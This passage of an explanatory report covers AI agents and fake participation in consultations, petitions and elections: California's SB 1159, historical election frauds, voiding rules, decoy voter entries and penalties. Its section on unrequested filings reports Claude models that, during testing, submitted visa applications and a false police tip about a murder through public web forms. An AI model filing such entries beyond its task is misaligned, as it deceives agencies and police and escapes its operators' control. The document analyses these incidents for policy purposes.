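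| Agent files in Rosa's name without her knowledge | Yes | Not if she also sends her own | No |

Services for the first situation already exist. An analysis by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1159* (2026), describes Objector, a British service that scans planning applications for grounds to object, ranks them by likely impact and writes letters and speeches. A couple in Kent designed it after spending, by their own estimate, hundreds of hours fighting a plan to convert a building near their home. If 500 neighbors each send an Objector letter, the council has 500 long, genuine letters to read.

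### California's SB 1159

California has written the distinction between people and agents into law. The governor signed SB 1159 on September 30, 2026, after the Assembly passed it 74 to 0 and the Senate approved the final version 37 to 0. GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) reproduces the text, which amends seven laws: two on access to public records, two on open meetings, the Administrative Procedure Act (which governs how state agencies make regulations), the Environmental Quality Act and the Coastal Act.

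In these laws, "person", "member of the public" and similar terms no longer include AI systems, autonomous agents or robots. Companies and associations still count as persons. People may use AI, including assistive technology for a disability, for their own dealings with an agency, as long as the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person". The law also bans knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person contacted or appeared before an agency.

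Rosa could therefore send her AI-drafted letter or have her agent file it. It is less clear whether an objection she has never seen counts as her own engagement. People will also dispute what counts as "ordinary". A reporter who uses an agent to ask all 58 California counties for the same document is doing normal journalism, but few other people send 58 requests in a day.

Supporters of the bill worried mainly about large numbers of automated comments, but also about large numbers of records requests, because staff must search files for each one. The Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1159* (2026) warns that an AI agent could file thousands of requests in an afternoon. The First Amendment Coalition, which campaigns for open government, and the civil liberties group Oakland Privacy opposed the bill, replying that agencies can already ask people to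 narrow a request that is too broad. That works for one enormous request, but it is harder to argue that a thousand small ones are too broad.

The opponents' other, more serious objection is that officials would have to question senders to find out whether a person wrote a message, even though Californians may comment at local meetings under an alias. Oakland Privacy feared that officials would answer unwelcome speech with "you're not human, you're an AI". The Assembly committee's analysts noted that no agency treated AI as a person, so it was "not entirely clear what effect this bill will have". The committee proposed adding the protection for people who use AI and the ban on faking a person's participation, and both are in the final law.

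### What the definition does for an agency

At a hearing in March, Senator Roger Niello asked how the bill would have prevented earlier floods of comments. Its author, Christopher Cabaldon, answered that "there's nothing to enforce in the bill", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2026). The bill did not yet include the ban and only freed agencies from having to treat a bot as a human being. Cabaldon gave the example of an AI-generated person who keeps appearing on video at a public meeting under different names. Under the bill, a clerk who recognized the trick would no longer have to hear the next 7,200 comments.

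Cabaldon conceded that text is harder to judge than video. The law lets agencies use detection tools that another California law requires large AI developers to provide. But as the Assembly committee describes them, these tools check audio, images and video, and each developer's tool covers only content from its own systems. An agency would therefore need another way to check 20,000 suspicious emails.

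Even a good text detector would work poorly in the case that most worried Cabaldon, a small town that receives 30,000 automated comments two days before a meeting and has to find the three or four real ones. If a detector judged 99 percent of comments correctly, about 300 automated ones would still get through. Senator Suzette Martinez Valladares asked whether a town that wrongly discarded a resident's comment might violate that person's First Amendment rights. Cabaldon agreed that the bill needed to address this, but the final law gives no appeal to people whose comments are wrongly rejected and does not protect agencies from liability.

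The definition mainly helps an agency that already has evidence from another source, such as server logs or a contact audit, by giving it a legal basis for setting the messages aside. Southern California's air regulator didn't have that evidence about the emails sent through CiviClick. Local governments supporting SB 1159 wrote that "many" of the people contacted knew nothing of the messages, but the Los Angeles Times had reported only that at least three said so. The ban on faking participation is more useful than the definition because it depends on whether the named person took part, so nobody has to establish how much of a letter a machine wrote.

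### Filings that nobody asked for

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during testing and internal use. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) does not name the organizations involved, but officials and journalists have identified three. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) covers visa applications, and *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (ABC News, 2026) describes a message to the police. The third case is the retrieval of Georgia voter data.

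| Agency | What the model did | What did not happen |
|---|---|---|
| US State Department | Submitted one visa application in May and 19 in August through a public form | The department processed none of them, and nobody broke into its systems |
| Philadelphia police | Submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder on July 18 | The tip never reached homicide detectives |
| Georgia Secretary of State | Collected aggregate counts of voters | The model obtained no individual records and didn't enter the registration system |

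None of these models cast a vote or altered a voter roll. Anthropic says the cases it found had "minimal real-world impact", while the White House's AI task force called them "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government and other systems. The known harm was small, but the visa forms and the police tip were false entries, even if nobody intended to deceive the agencies. California's ban would probably not cover such accidents, since it applies only to people who knowingly use AI to fake participation.

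The Philadelphia case shows how an agent can go wrong without breaking its instructions. Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but didn't forbid filling in forms. It used a form to tell the police that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. Anyone who sets up an agent would do better to forbid all official filings except those a user has approved, because a list of forbidden actions will always have gaps.

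The police department's system flagged the tip as spam, but officials haven't explained why, so we can't tell whether the system would catch another one. Anthropic discovered the tip after 72 days and told the police nine days later. The UK's vaping consultation was open for 56 days, so a similarly delayed warning about a false response could have arrived after the consultation closed. The White House has since demanded that AI companies report such incidents immediately, though Curi and colleagues note that it didn't say how it would enforce this.

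The Georgia case is different because the model filed nothing. Wickert and Groves report that it had apparently been helping a researcher with a statistics project, and that the totals could be derived from data the state sells to anyone. A state spokesman saw no reason to change the website. A citizen's agent must be able to read official data to be useful, so agencies should set separate rules for reading and filing.

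### Agents with general permission

An agent that files under general permission, as in Rosa's third situation, could help people who never answer consultations because they don't have time to find them. Organizations already pay staff to watch for new proposals and respond, and an agent could do the same for a nurse who works nights.

The objection is that an agent isn't a suitable participant, however well it writes. SB 1159's findings state that California's participation laws presuppose "consciousness, moral agency, deliberative judgment, and membership in the political community", which AI lacks. Consciousness is a poor test, because the law counts a corporation as a person even though it isn't conscious. Moral agency is a better test, because others can question the people who speak for a corporation and hold them responsible for what they say. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1159*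 (2026) cites federal patent guidance that compares AI to laboratory equipment. If an agent is only equipment, then Rosa is the participant, and the council has to ask whether she took part.

A citizen whose AI agent deliberates for her clearly hasn't taken part in the deliberation herself. People deliberate partly to hear objections and perhaps change their minds. If Rosa's agent spends the night debating with her neighbors' agents and accepts a compromise, Rosa has heard none of the arguments and may reject the deal the next morning. Defenders of delegation can point out that elected representatives also make deals without asking every voter, but voters choose representatives in a public contest and can vote them out. Rosa may not even know that her agent made a deal.

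Agents may also misjudge what their users want. Suppose every resident delegates to an agent, and s is the true share who support the bike lane. If agents report a share a of the supporters as opponents, and a share b of the opponents as supporters, then:

reported support = s × (1 − a) + (1 − s) × b

| True support | Supporters misreported | Opponents misreported | Reported support |
|---|---|---|---|
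| 55% | 0% | 0% | 55% |
| 55% | 10% | 10% | 54% |
| 55% | 10% | 0% | 49.5% |

Agents' errors barely matter here unless they all go in one direction, in which case they erase the majority. That is a real danger if most residents rely on the same few AI models, because a model's bias could affect all its users in the same way. The simulated Korean citizens that Jang and colleagues tested gave answers that differed widely from national survey results. An agent that has read years of Rosa's messages should do better, but that should be tested. An organizer could ask a random sample of users for their own opinions before showing them their agents' answers.

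### Real supporters with AI-written messages

Message-writing apps such as LogiVote reverse this arrangement, because the campaign decides what to say and a real supporter sends it. SB 1159 would seem to allow a supporter to send such a message to an agency, since sending one letter is ordinary participation. Cabaldon told the Senate committee that the bill was not meant to diminish mass campaigns by groups such as labor unions, as long as a human was involved somewhere.

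But AI rewording can hide from officials that one organization is behind all the letters. A campaign that wants credit for its supporters could put its name on every letter, so officials could group the letters and treat them as one argument with many backers. Officials can require platforms that submit letters in bulk to include the campaign's name, but they can do little about a supporter who pastes the text into a form.

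Tapping a button to send an AI-written letter is weaker evidence of agreement than signing a letter you wrote yourself. The supporter may not have read the letter, and the model may have added details to make it sound personal. If the model writes that a supporter named Rosa has a daughter who was hit by a car on Mill Road, and Rosa has no daughter, the council receives false testimony from a real resident. Before accepting a letter from a campaign platform, a consultation site could show the sender the full text and ask them to confirm that any personal facts in it are true.

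### Choosing a rule

An official has four main options for agents.

| Rule | What it does well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Tells officials how a comment reached them | Dishonest operators won't disclose |
| Approval of each filing | Ensures that the user knows about the entry | People may approve without reading |
| One agent per verified person | Stops one operator from filing thousands of entries | Everyone has to prove who they are |
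| No agents | Easy to explain | Hard to enforce online, and shuts out people who need help |

California's 2018 disclosure law for election campaigns forbids using a bot to influence a vote while deceiving people about its artificial identity. In a consultation, asking "Did you use AI?" would reveal little, since many people will soon answer yes. It is more useful to ask who chose the position and who filed the comment.

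Requiring a citizen's approval only works if her agent can't give it for her. An agent that reads her email can click a confirmation link, so anything that officials count should require approval through something the agent doesn't control, such as a code mailed to her home or a fingerprint on her phone. This would be excessive for a comment that only offers an argument.

Proxy voting, in which one person casts another's ballot, is a useful precedent. In Britain, a voter who can't get to the polling station may apply to the election office in advance to name a particular person as proxy. The voter can still vote in person if they arrive before the proxy has voted. Since the Elections Act 2022, nobody may act as proxy for more than four people, only two of whom can be ordinary domestic voters. This limit keeps an organizer from collecting the votes of a whole street.

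Most of this also applies to agents. A citizen could register one agent for one consultation and override it at any time before the deadline. The limit of four is harder to copy, because even if every resident has a separate agent, the same company's model may run 50,000 of them. Limiting each model to four users would make no sense, so officials have to limit what agents may decide. Rosa's agent could deliver a position that she has approved, but it couldn't choose one for her. She could check her agent more easily than a human proxy, because the secret ballot hides whether a proxy followed instructions, while a council can mail her a copy of what her agent filed.

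The rule should also depend on what the entry is for. A regulator that weighs arguments can accept them from any source, including an agent acting under general permission, and leave them out of any total. A person must confirm testimony. Where officials count supporters and opponents, each entry should come from a verified person who has approved that position. In an election, the voter or a human proxy should cast the ballot. Voters who can't mark a paper ballot may use a machine that records their choices, but it shouldn't make the choices for them.

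## Investigating fraud, undoing its effects and punishing it

An official who suspects fraud has to save the evidence, estimate how many entries are false, decide whether the result can stand and find out who was responsible. The last job usually takes longest and sometimes fails, as it did with the UK's vaping consultation. The official therefore shouldn't wait to identify a culprit before correcting the result.

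### Saving the evidence

In 1947, a grand jury in Kansas City, Missouri, returned 71 indictments over the previous year's primary. Prosecutors stored the suspect ballots in a courthouse vault. Flatland's *A Sordid History of Kansas City Election Fraud* recounts that somebody blew the vault open on the night of May 28 and took much of the evidence, and the investigation collapsed.

Scans stored elsewhere would have saved part of the case, although pencil dents and fingerprints exist only on the original paper. Digital records are easier to copy, but many systems delete them automatically. An agency should first suspend deletion, then copy its server logs and the submissions exactly as they arrived. If it gives a court a hash of each file, anyone can later check that nobody altered the copies. The agency should also ask outside companies to keep their records before it announces its suspicions,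 because the announcement will warn the operator.

### How five frauds came to light

| Election | What exposed the fraud | Reported scale | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kansas City, 1936 | Erasures and pencil marks on ballots | 73 altered ballots in one precinct | More than 250 convictions across the city |
| Chicago, 1982 | An insider's tip, then computer matching | About 100,000 votes, by a prosecutor's estimate | 63 convictions |
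| Miami, 1997 | Absentee ballot paperwork | Hundreds of ballots | A court discarded all absentee ballots and changed the winner |
| Tower Hamlets, London, 2014 | A legal challenge by four residents | Possibly hundreds of ballots in one person's handwriting, among other offenses | New election |
| North Carolina's Ninth District, 2018 | Unusual absentee returns | Possibly more than 1,000 ballots or request forms | New election |

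In the Kansas City case, prosecutors won without a confession or an eyewitness. In *Shannabarger v. United States* (1938), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit describes 73 ballots on which someone had erased a Republican mark and added a Democratic one. An FBI examiner concluded that one person had changed 29 of them and at least three others had changed the rest. The new marks on ballots from late in the day had left dents in ballots from early morning, so someone must have added those marks after the officers emptied the box. One ballot carried the fingerprints of a party precinct captain, who had no right to handle it.

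Missouri numbered its ballots, which let prosecutors find 40 voters and show them what had happened to their votes. The same numbers would have let a corrupt official look up how anyone had voted. A fully secret ballot prevents that, but investigators then often can't tell whose vote was changed.

Chicago's investigation began with a party worker whose precinct captain had promised a city job for help with the fraud and then broken the promise. *Where There's Smoke, There's Fire* (von Spakovsky, 2008) describes how the FBI wrote a program to compare voting records with death, prison and utility records. The program found more than 3,000 votes in dead people's names and more than 31,000 people who seemed to have voted twice. Some of the apparent double voters may have been false matches, but agents also compared signatures and asked voters whether they had voted. The Democratic candidate for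 governor, whom the fraud had favored, still lost by 5,074 votes.

In Miami, the investigators worked for Joe Carollo, the mayor who had lost the election. The Florida Third District Court of Appeal's *In Re Protest Election Returns and Absentee Ballots* (1998) lists 225 illegal absentee ballots identified by a document examiner, 113 false voter addresses, 14 stolen ballots and 140 ballots with false witness statements. Twenty-nine "ballot brokers" had obtained or witnessed more than 480 ballots, and all 29 refused to testify.

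Private citizens also had to bring the Tower Hamlets case, and the hearing lasted ten weeks (Bridge, 2015). Local Government Lawyer's *Election petition system “obsolete and unfit for purpose”* reports that the judge, Richard Mawrey, criticized this reliance on private challenges. Private challenges are even less suited to consultations, because a person whose name appears on a false comment may never learn of it and has no lost office to win back.

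North Carolina's election board ran its own investigation before certifying a winner. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Voter Fraud Investigation Delays North Carolina Election Results* (2018) reports that the board was looking into an unusual number of absentee ballots, allegedly returned by people connected to the Republican candidate, Mark Harris. Staff interviewed 142 voters and subpoenaed financial and phone records, according to Eastern North Carolina Now's *State Board unanimously orders new election in 9th Congressional District*.

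### Deciding whether the result stands

Suppose Adams beats Baker by 700 votes, and investigators find that 900 of the ballots were tainted. Nobody knows how those ballots were marked. If x of them were for Adams and the rest for Baker, then without them:

Adams's lead = 700 − x + (900 − x) = 1,600 − 2x

Baker really won only if more than 800 of the 900, or 89 percent, were for Adams.

| How people marked the 900 ballots | Result without them |
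|---|---|
| All for Adams | Baker wins by 200 |
| 800 for Adams, 100 for Baker | Tie |
| 52 percent for Adams | Adams wins by 664 |
| All for Baker | Adams wins by 1,600 |

If the ballots came from voters who forgot to sign, they probably resemble the others and Adams won. If Adams's campaign organized the ballots, Baker may well have won. Courts handle this uncertainty in different ways.

Florida's courts have held that if there are more than enough invalid absentee ballots to change the result, only the votes cast on machines at polling places count. With 900 tainted ballots and a margin of 700, a court could discard every absentee ballot. In England, a judge asks whether corruption was so widespread that it "may reasonably be supposed" to have affected the result, according to Local Government Lawyer's report on the Tower Hamlets ruling. Under that test, 900 ballots organized by Adams's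 supporters would probably be enough, but 900 organized by Baker's would not, since removing them would only increase Adams's lead.

North Carolina's board relied less on arithmetic. Harris led by 905 votes, and *In North Carolina, Investigators Find Ballot 'Scheme' in House Race* reports that the scheme potentially involved more than 1,000 absentee ballots or request forms. Even if 1,000 false votes had been cast, removing them would have changed the winner only if about 95 percent were for Harris. The board instead found irregularities "so pervasive that its results are tainted", according to Democracy Docket's *North Carolina Election Contest*. Harris had called for a new election by then, which made the decision easier. Testing whether the results are tainted suits a fraud whose size nobody can establish, but it gives officials wide discretion, which a partisan board could abuse.

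In Miami, the trial judge's remedy was a new election. The appeals court instead discarded about 5,000 absentee ballots, which made Carollo mayor because he had been only about 160 votes short of outright victory in the first round. The court reasoned that absentee voting is a privilege, and that cheats would have little to fear if the worst consequence of fraud were another election. It also didn't want to cancel the votes of more than 40,000 people who had voted in person.

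The weakness of this remedy is that it threw out honest absentee votes. The court's counts of suspect ballots add up to at most about 970, so it discarded some 4,000 ballots without specific evidence against them. McCauley (2000), in *Florida Absentee Voter Fraud*, argues that judges need more freedom to choose between the two remedies, but accepts that the Miami outcome may have been right. Because the Florida rule discards the whole category no matter who committed the fraud, a candidate who expects to do badly among absentee voters could also gain by tainting some of their ballots. A new election is usually safer when officials can't separate the false votes from the real ones.

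### Petitions and consultations

Voiding is simpler for a petition because every signature counts in its favor. If a petition needs 10,000 signatures and has 11,000, it still qualifies if 900 are forged, but not if 1,100 are. It is better to strike the forgeries and prosecute the forgers than to reject the whole petition to punish the organizers. Rejecting it would silence the people who really signed, and would let an opponent defeat a petition by adding a few forgeries.

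A consultation has no winning margin, so the agency has to determine whether the fake comments affected its decision. If they only repeated arguments that real people also made, the agency can disregard them. If the agency relied on false testimony, such as 300 invented homeowners describing their rewiring costs, it should reopen comments on that point. If the number of letters swayed board members, they should vote again with a corrected count.

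Nichols, who led California's state air board for 17 years, writes in *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* that the flood of emails to Southern California's air regulator "seemingly worked". Nichols wants prosecutors to find out who paid for the campaign and where the names came from. The regulator could hold another vote without waiting for the prosecutors. But if fake comments always led to a new comment period, anyone who profits from delay could buy one cheaply. An agency should therefore reopen only the questions the fakes affected and set a short deadline.

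### Finding an operator who has no accomplices

An operator who uses software doesn't need party workers, who might later feel cheated and report the fraud to a newspaper. But investigators don't always depend on insiders. In the North Carolina case, the board ordered a new election even though Leslie McCrae Dowless, the political operative at the center of the case, declined to testify. In an AI campaign, business and computer records would serve as evidence, as pencil marks did in Kansas City.

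| Record | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Agency's server logs | When comments arrived and from which addresses | The addresses may belong to a relay service |
| AI company's account records | Who generated the text | A model running on the operator's own computer leaves no such record |
| Payment records | Who paid for the service | The payer may be a front group or a stolen card |
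| Vendor's contract and messages | What the client ordered | The client may have known nothing of the forgery |
| Vendor's consent records | Whether each person agreed | The vendor may have invented them |

Each record proves only one link between fake comments and the people responsible. Suppose server logs trace 11,000 comments to one campaign company, a consultant appears on its invoices, and the consultant's bank records show payments from a trade association. These records show who financed the campaign but not who decided to use people's names without asking. A message saying "we need 11,000 letters by Friday, real or not" would show who made that decision, whereas a contract to recruit supporters would suggest that the company did. New York's attorney general has held such companies to account, reaching settlements with several that had supplied fake net neutrality comments.

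Election law offers one way to hold clients liable without proving what they knew. According to CaseMine, the Tower Hamlets court held the mayor, Lutfur Rahman, liable for the acts of his agents, including campaign staff and supporters acting on his behalf. A similar rule for consultations would give clients a reason to check how their vendors get names. It should cover only people the client hired or directed. Otherwise, a client could be liable for letters that a stranger forged to help or discredit it.

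### Duties for campaign companies

These investigations would be much easier if companies that submit comments or signatures in bulk had to keep logs, name their clients and confirm that each person agreed.

The logs should record when each person approved a message, the text they saw and how the company reached them. The main objection is privacy, because the logs also list people's political opinions. The company should therefore encrypt the logs, hand them over only for an official inquiry and delete them once the deadline for challenging the decision has passed.

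Naming clients could expose people who support unpopular causes or campaign against their own employer. That is a good reason to let individuals give their names to the agency in confidence, but a weaker reason to keep secret the name of a company that wants to change the regulations that apply to it. The rule also has to cover the people behind the client. Nichols points out that the Common Sense Coalition, which ran the Bay Area campaign, is a project of a business group whose members include Chevron, so an agency would have learned little from the coalition's name alone.

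Confirming consent reduces participation, since some real supporters will ignore a second message. The agency can limit this loss by running a contact audit on a random sample instead.

Small groups shouldn't have to do all this to send 40 letters about a playground. A threshold of 500 messages would exempt them, but it would have to apply to each client's whole campaign, or companies would send batches of 499. Dishonest and foreign companies may ignore the rules, but the agency can still leave their submissions out of its totals, even if it never catches them.

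### Decoy entries

A decoy entry is an invented person whom officials add to one copy of a list. If each recipient's copy contains different decoys, officials can trace a leaked copy to its recipient.

In April 2026, the Canadian province of Alberta discovered that a separatist group, the Centurion Project, had put a searchable database of voters online. Decoy names in the voter list let investigators trace each copy to its source, according to a court report quoted in *Elections Alberta Investigating Provincial Elector List Published by Separatist Activists*. Elections Alberta had lawfully given this copy to the Republican Party of Alberta, which supports independence. A court ordered the party and the Centurion Project to name everyone who had received the list, according to Elections Alberta's *Message to Albertans from the Chief Electoral Officer* (2026). The agency also began searching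 every new petition for the decoys in the party's copy, because anyone copying names from the list might copy a decoy too.

The first big test was a petition for a referendum on Alberta's independence. Elections Alberta's *Citizen Initiative Petition Verification Completed, Results Announced* (2026) reports that none of the 286,593 signatures used a decoy's name. How reassuring that is depends on how many decoys there were. If a forger copies names at random:

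chance of copying at least one decoy = 1 − (1 − names copied / names on list)^decoys

| Names copied from a list of 3 million | With 20 decoys | With 900 decoys |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6% | 95% |
| 100,000 | 49% | Over 99.9% |

With only 20 decoys, officials would probably miss a forger who copied 10,000 names. A forger could also remove the decoys by comparing two parties' copies or checking each name against other records. Finding no decoys on a petition is therefore weak evidence that it is genuine.

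Finding a decoy is much stronger evidence. A real supporter can't have signed as somebody who doesn't exist, so a single decoy shows that names came from the list, as long as no real person shares the decoy's name and address. The decoy identifies only the copy of the list, not the person who used it. Someone may have stolen the file, or planted the name to frame the party.

Elections Alberta also phoned 952 people named on the petition to complete 384 checks, and none of them reported that someone had used their name fraudulently. If these people were typical, at most about 0.8 percent of signatures were forged in this way. But staff used the contact details on the petition sheets, which a forger could have supplied, so this check was weaker than a contact audit based on the voter list.

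Decoys could help with consultations too. A regulator that receives 20,000 comments could ask the election office to search them for decoy names. This would work only if the sender had taken names from the voter list, since a commercial database wouldn't contain the decoys. Because decoys are phantom voters created on purpose, officials must keep them out of the poll book and any system that mails ballots or draws citizens for a panel.

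In September, Alberta's government temporarily limited parties' copies of the voter list to the number of voters in each area, as Farrell (2026) reports in *Alberta changes voter list rules, eyes new legislation after privacy breach*. This protects voters' privacy but prevents parties from spotting false names the way the candidate in Millbourne did. A list with names and addresses but no phone numbers would be a better compromise, though people in danger, such as survivors of domestic violence, need a way to keep their addresses off it.

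### Charges and penalties

Punishing someone requires stronger proof than correcting a result. The Florida court replaced Miami's mayor, Xavier Suarez, although the trial judge had found no evidence that Suarez knew of the fraud. In Tower Hamlets, the court used the criminal standard of proof to decide whether anyone had committed corrupt practices, but the lower civil standard to decide whether general corruption had affected the result. Rahman, who denied wrongdoing, lost his office and couldn't stand for election for five years, according to 11KBW's *Local Government Election Court*.

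In the Kansas City precinct, the two party captains got three years in prison, while the clerks who signed the false returns got a month in jail. Giving organizers the longest sentences makes sense, and in an AI campaign the organizer may be the only person to punish. But few false votes lead to a charge. Chicago prosecutors indicted 65 people for an estimated 100,000 fraudulent votes, or about one person for every 1,500 votes, after an investigation that occupied the whole local FBI office for a week.

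Slow prosecution can also leave a suspect free to continue. The Associated Press (2018) reports that North Carolina's election officials sought criminal charges against Dowless after the 2016 election, but prosecutors hadn't indicted him before the disputed 2018 race.

A bill before Alberta's legislature in early December 2026 would raise the maximum fine for misusing the voter list from $100,000 to $1 million and allow up to two years in jail. In *Alberta’s elections agency calls for stricter voter list changes, more authority*, Farrell (2026) quotes the elections agency's reply that higher penalties "will not be a deterrent if the (agency) cannot initiate investigations". Since 2025, the agency has needed reasonable grounds to believe that an offense has occurred before it can investigate. It knew of possible misuse of the list for a few weeks before it opened its investigation. The justice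 minister's office calls it "completely inaccurate" to blame the law for the delay.

The agency has the better argument about deterrence, because a tenfold increase in fines deters few people if the chance of being caught is close to zero. A lower threshold could let officials use investigations to harass political opponents. Alberta could limit that risk by letting the agency preserve records and ask for voluntary answers on reasonable suspicion, but requiring a judge's approval before it seizes documents or compels anyone to answer.
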